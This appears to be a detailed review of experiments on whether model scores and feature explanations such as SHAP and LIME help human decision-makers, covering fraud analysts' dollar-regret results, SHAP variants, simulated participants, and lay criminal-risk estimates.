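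Suppose a payment is worth $v$ dollars. If it is legitimate and the analyst approves it, the merchant earns $v$ now and expects the customer to bring in $\lambda v$ later. If the analyst declines it, the merchant loses the sale only with probability $\beta$, since the customer may use another card, and loses the customer's future business with probability $\delta$. The expected loss from declining a legitimate payment is therefore $(\beta + \delta\lambda)v$.

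Declining a fraud neither earns nor costs anything. Approving one costs $\alpha v$, which covers the lost goods and the card processor's fee, and also the risk of attracting more fraudsters or a penalty from the processor. Adding up the losses and dividing by what perfect decisions would have earned gives

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{legitimate, declined}} + \alpha\,V_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

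where each $V$ is the total dollar value of the payments described.

In the longer preprint, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), the team explains its choice of values. Customers had returned 2.3 times on average within a year, so the team set $\lambda$ to 3 to cover several years. The analysts said that missing a fraud was much worse than losing a sale, so it set $\alpha$ to 3. (Both versions of the paper give $\alpha$ as −3, treating it as negative revenue, but the formula needs a positive cost.) The data couldn't show how often a declined customer paid another way, so $\beta$ is 0.5. The merchant was confident of keeping its customers, so $\delta$ is 0.1.

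With these values, a legitimate payment is worth $4v$, declining it loses $0.8v$ and approving a fraud loses $3v$. Here are four invented payments:

| Payment | Truth | Decision | Possible revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | legitimate | approved | $400 | $400 |
| $50 | legitimate | declined | $200 | $160 |
| $40 | fraudulent | approved | $0 | −$120 |
| $200 | fraudulent | declined | $0 | $0 |

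The merchant earned $440 of a possible $600, so the regret is 160/600, or 26.7%. A second analyst who made the opposite decision on every payment would also be right twice out of four, but would lose $80 on the legitimate $100 payment and $600 on the $200 fraud, a regret of 680/600, or 113%.

If the first analyst had escalated the $40 fraud to a senior colleague, regret would have fallen to 6.7%. Amarasinghe et al. assume that the senior colleague always decides correctly, but they add 600 seconds to the decision time for the extra investigation.

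At these prices, an analyst should decline a payment once the probability of fraud passes 21%. Above that point, the expected loss from approving, $3v$ times the probability of fraud, exceeds the expected loss from declining, $0.8v$ times the probability that the payment is legitimate.

### What changed with the score and the explanations

| Condition | Regret (%) | Time (s) | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Legitimate declined (%) | Precision (%) | Approved / declined / escalated (%) |
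|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 71.7 / 22.4 / 5.9 |
| Model-only | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 42.0 | 80.8 / 17.0 / 2.2 |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 38.4 | 83.1 / 13.7 / 3.2 |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 37.0 | 81.7 / 15.5 / 2.8 |
| LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 43.3 | 85.2 / 12.2 / 2.6 |
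| Random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 42.0 | 85.5 / 13.3 / 1.2 |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 36.5 | 85.8 / 12.6 / 1.6 |

Precision is the share of payments counted as fraud that really were fraudulent.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because someone who approved every payment without reviewing it would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions. That policy doesn't score well on regret. If every payment had the same value, approving everything would produce a regret of about 13%, and declining everything 20%.

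The model's score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03), but regret fell by only 0.6 points, well within chance. The analysts declined fewer legitimate payments but caught about as many frauds as before. Avoiding a false alarm saves the merchant 0.8 times the payment's value, compared with three times for catching a fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated regret for a grid of other values of $\alpha$ (1 to 6) and $\lambda$ (0 to 5), and no two conditions differed significantly at any combination.

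Feature scores did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the model's score alone. Analysts took 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). The 6-second difference with LIME was not significant. If the scores don't measurably improve decisions, the extra time only adds to the merchant's costs.

But finding no significant difference is weak evidence that decisions were equally good. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, and analysts caught a smaller share of them with each kind of feature score (about 39% for TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME pooled) than with the model's score alone (49%). If feature scores had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the experiment can't rule out either a real loss or no effect.

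### Where the seconds went

The mean times include the 600-second penalty for each escalation. An escalation rate of 5.9% therefore adds 35.4 seconds to the data-only average, and a rate of 2.2% adds 13.2 seconds to the model-only average. Subtracting the penalties gives an estimate of the time the analysts spent on each payment.

| Condition | Mean time | Escalation penalty | Analyst's own time |
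|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 79.2 s | 35.4 s | 43.8 s |
| Model-only | 51.3 s | 13.2 s | 38.1 s |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 19.2 s | 48.1 s |
| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 16.8 s | 48.8 s |
| LIME | 57.7 s | 15.6 s | 42.1 s |
| Random features | 56.3 s | 7.2 s | 49.1 s |
| Irrelevant features | 62.2 s | 9.6 s | 52.6 s |

About 22 of the 28 seconds the model's score saved came from fewer escalations, and under 6 from faster work at the screen. The time the score saves a merchant therefore depends mainly on how long a senior analyst really takes to review an escalated payment. With TreeSHAP, about 10 of the 16 extra seconds were the analysts' own time, and the other 6 came from escalations rising from 2.2% to 3.2%, or by about five payments. Analysts spent longer at the screen with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter than with no model.

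Analysts were 11 seconds slower with TreeSHAP than with the placebo lists of random features (p = 0.08), but a second faster without the escalation penalties. The gap comes from escalations, so it offers little support for Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the random lists, near the end of the experiment.

In interviews afterwards, one of the three analysts reported using the lists to find parts of the data worth a closer look, depending on whether earlier lists had made sense. Another stopped using an explanation if it didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read every list and checked it against the payment's details. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that being in an experiment prompted some of this checking, so the lists might take less time to use in live work.

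### Discrimination and threshold

Amarasinghe and colleagues do not report d′, which measures how well analysts separate fraudulent from legitimate payments, or the decision threshold $c$. The values below were calculated for this report from their published shares of frauds caught and legitimate payments declined.

| Condition | d′ | Threshold $c$ | Cheapest $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
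| Model-only | 1.16 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

For LIME, the calculation uses a false-alarm rate of 8.9%, because the printed 8% is inconsistent with the accuracy and precision in the same row. With 8%, d′ would be 1.12 and $c$ would be 0.85.

The researchers treat every escalation as a correct decision, so an escalated fraud counts as a hit even though the analyst only expressed doubt. The published rates fit this way of counting, since those for TreeSHAP imply that 14.7% of payments counted as identified frauds, although analysts declined only 13.7%. If 15% of escalated payments were fraudulent, excluding all escalated payments would lower d′ from 0.85 to about 0.73 in the data-only condition, where escalations were most common, and by 0.04 to 0.07 in the other three.

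On these figures, the analysts were best at spotting fraud when they saw the model's score without an explanation, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. With about 75 frauds and 425 legitimate payments per condition, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two d′ values is about ±0.46, and no difference in the table is that large. The margin would be wider if it accounted for all the decisions coming from the same three people.

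The rise in $c$, the level of suspicion analysts needed before declining, is clearer. It was 0.31 higher with TreeSHAP and 0.35 higher with LIME than with the case data alone, and both differences exceed the margin of about 0.23. Compared with the model's score alone, which isolates the effect of the feature scores, the rises were 0.18 and 0.22, slightly below the margin. The threshold was also high with the placebo lists, at 0.78 with random features and 0.92 with irrelevant ones. These results therefore don't tie the change to what TreeSHAP or LIME calculated. The analysts may have become more lenient because there was a list on the screen, or because they were further into the experiment.

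The last column gives the threshold that would minimise regret if all payments had the same value. It follows from the prices and the fraud rate:

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{0.85 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 3} \approx \frac{0.41}{d'}$$

The analysts were close to this threshold with the case data alone and too lenient in the other three conditions, but this leniency raised regret only slightly. With TreeSHAP, moving to the best threshold would lower regret from about 10.3% to 10.0% on equal-sized payments, because the extra frauds caught would come with many more false alarms. For a large improvement, analysts would need to distinguish fraud from legitimate payments more accurately, which the feature scores were supposed to help them do.

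### Placebo lists and confidence

Amarasinghe and colleagues built the irrelevant lists from facts that an analyst could verify but that did not correlate with fraud, such as the house number, the number of cents in the price and the first letter of the email address. For each payment, the software picked six of these facts at random and coloured each one red or green at random.

Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with both irrelevant features and TreeSHAP. Accuracy was also similar. This is the most direct evidence in either experiment that the content of the feature scores did little to improve the decisions. The share of frauds caught fell to 29.9% with irrelevant features, but this was only six or seven fewer payments than with TreeSHAP.

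The analysts' ratings did depend on the content. After each decision, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They chose 5 ("I'm sure") on 12% of decisions with the case data alone, 24% with the model's score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The TreeInterpreter and LIME results differ significantly from the result with the model's score alone. With the placebo lists, confidence was about the same as with the score alone. The analysts also rated the available information lower with the placebos than with the case data alone, although the same case data were still on the screen.

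So the analysts could tell a sensible list from a silly one, but there is no sign that this helped them judge the payment. They were more confident with real explanations, but their behaviour didn't reflect this, since they escalated slightly more often than with the model's score alone. The section on why agreement can rise without better judgement discusses possible reasons.

The analysts' ratings don't identify a best method either. In 2021 the same analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, which Jesus and colleagues attributed to its repetitive lists. In the later experiment, LIME had the highest ratings for confidence and for quality of information (4 or 5 out of 5 on 68% of payments, against 54% with the model's score alone), but also the highest regret. The questions were different, but a company choosing a method by its analysts' ratings could have reached opposite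 conclusions from the two surveys.

### Why the two experiments differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their result as drastically different from that of Jesus and colleagues (2021), whom they credit with finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy. Jesus and colleagues did find higher accuracy with explanations than with the model's score alone, but they state that the difference was not statistically significant. The significant difference was a drop in accuracy when analysts first saw the model's score. The two experiments are therefore compatible on whether feature scores improve accuracy beyond the model's score, but they conflict on the effect of the model's score itself.

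Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate confused analysts who expected much less fraud. The decline rates support this. With only the case data, the analysts declined 25% of payments in 2021, when almost half were fraudulent, and 22% in the later experiment, when 15% were. They seem to have declined payments at about their usual rate both times, which would explain why they missed so many frauds in 2021.

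The sample's fraud rate doesn't explain why analysts did worse with the model's score. Applying the 2021 rates of hits and false alarms to a sample with 15% fraud still gives a drop in accuracy, from 77% to 72%. Resampling may also have made the score misleading, because payments with a given score were now fraudulent far more often than the analysts had learned to expect. But if a familiar score had reassured the analysts, they would have declined fewer payments of both kinds, and in 2021 they declined fewer fraudulent payments and more legitimate ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished fraudulent from legitimate payments, fell from 0.64 to 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.55. The simplest remaining explanation is that much of the drop was due to chance.

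### What three analysts can show

Three reviewers are too few to say how analysts in general respond. Amarasinghe and colleagues say these were all the analysts the partner organisation had for this work, and that randomising payments still allows a fair comparison between conditions. They also fitted regressions that adjust for the analyst and the payment's value, and the time differences barely changed. The model's score saved 27.9 seconds, while TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter added 15.9 and 14.2 seconds. This addresses the concern that one slow analyst produced the averages. The results may still not hold for other analysts, since the interviews suggest that habits vary a good deal.

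The fixed order of the conditions is harder to deal with, because no regression can separate the effect of a condition from the effect of its place in the sequence. Practice usually makes people faster, which could account for part of the time saved with the model's score. The slowdown with feature scores is more convincing, because it happened when practice should have been making the analysts faster. The rise in confidence also looks like more than growing familiarity, because it disappeared when the analysts were given the placebo lists.

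Other studies of fraud and risk alerts have so far had similar results. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) found no significant benefit from SHAP among domain experts checking a classifier's alerts. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence for these experts. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports broadly the same result for simulated reviewers on the fraud task. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues (2026) found higher confidence but no higher accuracy among 37 participants.

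*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) concludes from the fraud study and a second project, on matching papers to reviewers, that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. The fraud study alone can't support such a broad conclusion, because it tested one display on payments that the merchant's model had already given uncertain scores. A list of reasons may be less useful for an uncertain score than for a confident one.

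The experiment also gave the analysts no chance to learn when the lists deserved attention. They normally get regular feedback, including examples of payments they got wrong, but they got none during the experiment. Chen and Talwalkar explain that a longer study would have been difficult because the analysts were fitting it in around their daily work. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose a training period with a performance review before any measurement begins. The analysts asked for similar feedback on the screen itself, including a record of how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments and a check of the highlighted features against their team's past decisions. One also wanted all the important details in a single window to save scrolling.

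## Whether the version of the scores matters

The fraud experiments tested only LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, so another way of calculating the scores might have helped the analysts more. In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in the values the software fills in for a column it treats as missing. No version reliably made decisions more accurate. Some made people more confident, but the usual computer tests of explanation quality did not predict which versions would do so.

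### Eight versions on one screen

The 37 participants made 3,735 decisions on cases from five datasets, covering pregnancy risk, German bank loans, home-equity credit, income and real card payments. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, though 18 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest feature scores, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the raw data. They answered "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. Each person saw different versions of the scores on the same screen in a randomised design, and the control condition left out the explanation.

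Standard software uses different shortcuts for different versions of SHAP, so a comparison can confuse the effect of the version with the effect of the shortcut. To avoid this, the team trained neural networks to produce the scores for every version, an approach used earlier in *FastSHAP* (2021). Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

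where $v_x(S)$ is the output for case $x$ with only the features in $S$ available, $\pi(S)$ is KernelSHAP's weight and $\hat\phi_i(x)$ is the network's score for feature $i$. The network's scores for a set of features should add up to the change in output that those features produce together. KernelSHAP solves this problem afresh for each case. The network learns from many cases in advance and then scores a new one in a single quick calculation. Switching to another version of SHAP changes only $v_x$.

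The networks approximated some versions of the scores better than others. The network's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run 90% of the time for the zero-baseline version, 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. The conditional and counterfactual versions later raised confidence the most, but that result is for the networks' approximations and may not hold for exact scores.

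### Measuring scores without people

Researchers often choose between explanation methods with offline measures, which need only the model and the scores. The deletion test removes a case's features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks how quickly the model becomes unsure. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the case without its top $k$ features, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when the model gives a probability of 50%. With $d$ features, the score is

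$$1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}$$

and lower is better. Suppose removing all three features of a case raises entropy from 0.2 to 1.0. A good ranking might take it through 0.8 and 0.9 on the way, for a score of 0.125. A poor ranking that takes it through 0.3 and 0.5 scores 0.5.

Entropy can stay the same even when the prediction changes a lot. In the earlier fraud example, correcting the mismatched address lowers the fraud probability from 0.70 to 0.30. Both values have the same entropy, so this test would record no effect. Other versions of the test avoid the problem by measuring the drop in the prediction itself. Sarpong and Commey describe this as one of several approaches that are not equivalent.

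The insertion test reverses the deletion test, starting with no features and adding the highest-ranked first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes it as tracking how close the output gets to that for the full case. A higher score is better. Both tests must replace missing features with something, which again raises the problem of what "absent" means. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, for images, deletion scores depend heavily on the replacement. Replacements that remove more information also produce inputs less like the training data.

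Sensitivity measures how much the scores move when the case changes slightly:

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\phi(x+\epsilon)-\hat\phi(x)\rVert_2}{|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)|+\delta}$$

The numerator is the distance between the old and new scores, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a small change moves the scores from 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.24, and the output from 0.70 to 0.65, the sensitivity is about 0.82. Lower values mean steadier explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also use almost the same ratio, which they call contrastivity, to compare a case with an altered one on the other side of the decision boundary. Higher contrastivity is better.

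Sparsity measures how far a few features dominate. It divides the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\lVert\hat\phi(x)\rVert_1\,/\,\lVert\hat\phi(x)\rVert_2$$

The ratio is 1 if one feature has all the weight and 2 if four features share it equally, so a lower ratio means more concentrated scores. Designers often assume that concentrated scores are easier to read.

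Different versions did best on different measures. The zero-baseline version did best on deletion (0.11). The filtered conditional version did best on insertion (0.95), sparsity and contrastivity, but worst on sensitivity and third worst on deletion. A developer would have to decide which measure mattered before using these tests to choose a version.

### What changed for the participants

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed the decisions with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that allow for repeated decisions by the same person. They adjusted for the dataset, the model's uncertainty and error, and the participant's experience, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 75% accuracy means odds of 3. Multiplying those odds by an odds ratio of 1.19 gives 3.57, or 78% accuracy.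 An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower 75% accuracy to about 70%.

| Version | Missing columns filled with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | ×1.16 |
| Mean baseline | column averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | ×1.03 |
| Uniform | any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | ×1.11 |
| Marginal | values taken together from past cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | ×1.01 |
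| Joint-marginal | values taken separately for each column | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | ×1.06 |
| Conditional | values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | ×1.05 |
| Counterfactual | values from a changed case with another prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | ×1.00 |
| Filtered conditional | values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | ×1.04 |

Accuracy, confidence and time are relative to no explanation. Clarity is relative to the average explanation.

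None of the accuracy ratios differs significantly from 1, but the estimates are imprecise. For the conditional version, the standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. From a starting accuracy of 75%, that interval corresponds to accuracies from 67% to 81%, so the study could have missed a useful gain or a worrying loss. The marginal and joint-marginal versions produced very similar scores, yet they have the lowest and highest accuracy ratios in the table, which shows how noisy the estimates are.

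The evidence on confidence is stronger. If people rated their confidence "strong" in 40% of decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. The increases for the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions would remain significant after a correction for testing eight versions. The other five are less certain, and the uniform version hardly changed confidence. So showing a bar chart doesn't seem to raise confidence regardless of its content, which fits the fraud analysts' indifference to placebo lists.

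The versions differed most in how clear people found them. If people called half of all explanations clear, they would call 60% of joint-marginal explanations clear and 36% of zero-baseline ones. The zero-baseline version also slowed typical decisions by 16%, and the uniform version slowed them by 11%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the version had no meaningful effect on review time, which is fair for the slowest decisions but not for typical ones. A poor choice of version can therefore slow analysts down, even though no version clearly improved their decisions.

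Professional analysts decided about 12% faster than the others, with no significant difference in accuracy or confidence. The sample included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about how experts would respond to each version.

### Higher confidence and automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Neither confidence ratings nor overall accuracy measures whether people use the model's advice in this way.

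Accuracy can stay the same while people accept many more wrong predictions, as in the worked example in the first section. It also stays the same if everyone makes the same decisions as before but feels surer about them. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need to know how often people followed wrong predictions with and without each version of the scores. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues don't report those rates, although they logged the model's prediction and the person's decision for every review.

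They do report that people were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. This might mean that people followed the model's mistakes, or that the cases the model gets wrong are also hard for people. The result combines reviews with and without explanations, so it can't show that explanations made the problem worse. People were less confident on these cases, and even less confident when the model was uncertain, so their confidence did respond to difficulty.

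People can follow a model less when they are more confident. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence in a person's own first answer, before they saw the model's, lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting answer by about 42%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead asked how confident people were in a decision made with the model's score on the screen, so a high rating could mean trust in the model or in their own judgement.

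*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured agreement with the model and confidence separately in simulated parole decisions. Its 48 participants agreed with the model 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them. Neither agreement nor confidence changed significantly. Agreement alone can't distinguish over-reliance from justified reliance.

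The SHAP result still matters in practice. A manager who rechecked only decisions made with weak or moderate confidence would recheck fewer decisions under the conditional version, even though there is no sign that people made more correct decisions with it.

### Whether offline measures predict people's responses

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the offline measures of a case's explanation predicted how people rated it. None of the standard measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. They report that sparser scores were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the idea that shorter explanations reassure people. The direction of this result is unclear because their sparsity ratio is low for sparse scores, so a negative coefficient on the raw ratio would mean that sparser scores were associated with higher confidence. The averages for each version don't resolve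 this, because the conditional version had the most spread-out scores and raised confidence most, while the uniform version had the next most spread-out scores and raised it least.

Participants saw only four bars, while the offline measures used every feature, up to 54 of them in the fraud data. Much of the offline difference between the versions may therefore not have appeared in those bars.

Large differences in offline quality can matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 online participants wavy lines. A simulated AI's answer for each line depended on a hidden peak or valley. A heatmap marked a stretch of the line as important, and the researchers positioned it to overlap the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants guessed the AI's answers on 20 new lines.

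Participants were right 69.0% of the time at 100% overlap, 62.5% at 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop from 100% to 85% overlap was inconclusive, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that the AI used. The experiment used time series rather than tabular data, but it suggests that an offline test might help reject badly wrong explanations but not rank several reasonable ones.

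### Trained models in place of analysts

A more task-specific offline test trains a second model to stand in for the person. In the method from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), the researcher first collects examples of everything a participant would see, together with the correct answers to the participant's question. The researcher then trains the model on some of these examples, tests it on new ones, and repeats the process with each kind of explanation. If one explanation gives much higher accuracy, it probably makes useful information easier to find. The simulated user isn't affected by fatigue or bias, so its accuracy doesn't predict human accuracy. Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to screen explanations before a human study.

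*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* applied this to the later of the two fraud experiments. For each condition, it trained a random forest on 1,000 payments to predict fraud, then tested it on the 500 others that the real analysts had reviewed. The forest's inputs were the payment's data, the fraud model's score and, where relevant, the six largest feature scores. The table shows Percent Dollar Regret, so lower is better.

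| Condition | Fraud model alone | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the real analysts nor the simulated ones did significantly better with any explanation than with the model's score alone. The study treats this as initial evidence that simulations can anticipate human results, but two small tests that both fail to find a difference don't show that one can predict the other. The margins were also wide, with a 90% interval of 4.7% to 12.7% for the simulated analyst in the model-only condition.

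LIME came last for both kinds of analyst, which looks like a more specific match. However, each condition used different payments, and the fraud model, which doesn't use explanations, also did worst on the LIME set. Those payments may have been harder to classify, or mistakes on them more expensive, which could also explain part of LIME's high regret among the real analysts.

The simulated analysts were also compared with the fraud model to check that they weren't just copying its score. They all did better than the model, including the one that received no explanation. The improvement could therefore have come from the payment data, so it doesn't show that the analysts used the feature scores.

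The simulations were poor at predicting which individual payments the analysts would call fraudulent. Their AUC was 0.68 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fraud model's own score predicted the analysts' decisions about as well, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73, so training a simulation of the analyst gave no measurable improvement over using that score.

The simulation also can't measure how much feature scores help by directing a person's attention. The scores help a random forest only by making patterns easier to learn from 1,000 examples, but an analyst who already knows those patterns might just need a reminder to look at the delivery address.

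Simulations can still suggest designs worth testing. When the team hid the payment data and showed only the model's score and six feature scores, the simulated analyst's regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. A shorter screen might therefore save time with some methods. Interviews with the real analysts gave this idea mixed support, because they considered many features relevant when judging a payment legitimate.

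Language models have also been used as stand-ins for human participants. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), seven models reproduced most conclusions of one explanation study. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) extended the idea to 14 models and five studies, including one on predicting income from tabular data. The income study compared no AI help, a prediction with feature scores, and a prediction with similar past cases. All 14 models' rankings of these conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, but only four matched it exactly, and a random ranking of three conditions would correlate positively half the time. The study had no condition that showed a prediction alone, so even a perfect match would not isolate the effect of the feature scores.

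Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model can misjudge how well people will do and still rank two explanations correctly, as long as it misjudges both by similar amounts. Uneven errors reverse the ranking more easily when the real difference between the explanations is small. They found that rankings were most reliable when the explanations were very different in kind and had large effects on people. Eight versions of SHAP shown in the same kind of bar chart are nearly the opposite, so language models are unlikely to choose well between them.

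### Why proxy tasks can mislead

Tests with real people can also lead researchers to choose the wrong explanation if the task only stands in for the real decision. Buçinca and colleagues showed this with photographs of meals in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). In the proxy task, 183 people guessed whether an AI would classify a meal as high in fat. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

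In the guessing task, 62% of people said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals, but in the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. The two explanations led to similar accuracy overall. When the AI was wrong, however, people answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists, the explanation most people preferred in the decision task.

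One likely reason is that guessing the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can glance at it or ignore it. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the guessing task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking through each decision made the participants pay more attention to the explanations.

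## Risk estimates for defendants made by lay participants

Researchers who study criminal risk have had enough participants to assign different people to different conditions, which the fraud researchers did not. The participants are members of the public recruited online. They read a short profile of a defendant, with details such as age, current charge and prior convictions, and estimate how likely the defendant is to reoffend.

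### The data and the limits of prediction

Most of these experiments use one of two datasets. The news organisation ProPublica published one of them in 2016. It covers several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, and includes whether they reoffended within two years. Each person had a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that gives US courts a risk score for each defendant.

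The other dataset is called ICPSR after the archive that distributes it, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research. It comes from the US Department of Justice and covers 151,461 people arrested for felonies between 1990 and 2009. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, kept 47,141 black and white defendants whom courts had released before trial, since nobody can know what detained defendants would have done if released. Of those kept, 15.0% were rearrested before trial, 20.3% missed a court date, and 29.8% had at least one of these outcomes.

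Models predict these outcomes only moderately well. Green and Chen's model had an AUC of 0.67, which means it gave a randomly chosen defendant who broke the terms of release a higher risk than one who didn't about two times in three. COMPAS and other tools used by courts do about as well.

The model uses five facts about each defendant, but much of what a defendant does later depends on things the data doesn't include. Defendants with identical profiles later behave differently, so even a perfect model based on these five facts would often be wrong. Feature scores are based on the same facts, so they can't add the missing information.

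### Prediction score, gain and influence

Participants in these experiments usually give a probability instead of a yes or no, so Green and Chen needed measures that reward good probabilities. The prediction score for one estimate is

$$1-(f-o)^2$$

where $f$ is the estimated probability and $o$ is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.75.

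Gain compares a condition's average score $S_t$ with the data-only average $S_B$ and the model's own average $S_R$. Influence measures how far one person's estimate $p$ moved from the average data-only estimate $b$ towards the model's estimate $r$:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{S_t-S_B}{S_R-S_B},\qquad \text{influence}=\frac{p-b}{r-b}$$

Suppose people who see only a defendant's profile estimate the risk at 40% on average, the model estimates 70%, and a participant who sees the model's score estimates 60%. The participant has moved 20 of the 30 points toward the model, so influence is 0.67. If the defendant reoffends, the profile-only estimate scores 0.64, the model's 0.91 and the participant's 0.84. The participant has made up 0.20 of the 0.27 difference between the profile-only and model scores, so gain is 0.74.

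If the defendant doesn't reoffend, influence is still 0.67, but the participant scores 0.64, whereas the data-only estimate would have scored 0.84. Influence therefore measures how much the participant relied on the model, not whether doing so improved the score. Gain measures the benefit, but it is meaningful only as an average over many cases in which the model does better than people.

Gain was higher than influence in the first case because squaring penalises large misses heavily. Moving a fraction $I$ of the way to the model's estimate changes the score by that fraction of the difference in scores, plus a bonus of $I(1-I)(r-b)^2$, which is 0.02 here. People can get this bonus on every case even if they can't tell when the model is right.

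In June 2018, Green and Chen had 554 participants each assess 25 defendants from the ICPSR data. Participants' average score was 0.756 with the profile alone and 0.786 when they also saw the model's estimate. The model scored 0.807, so adding its estimate closed about 59% of the gap. The estimate's average influence on participants was 0.61. When it was higher than the average estimate made from the profile alone, it had more influence on estimates for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

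Part of the racial difference came from prior convictions. Black defendants had longer records on average, and participants raised their estimates for defendants with long records even though the model had already taken those records into account. Showing people which features the model used might stop them from counting those features twice.

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a March 2019 experiment in which 1,156 participants in the criminal-risk task each assessed 40 defendants. One of its six conditions listed the features that had notably raised or lowered the model's estimate. Participants who saw this list did better than those who saw only the defendant's profile. So did everyone else who saw the model's estimate, except a group that learned the true outcome after each answer. Participants did best when they gave an estimate,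 saw the model's, and then answered again. They showed racial bias in every condition.

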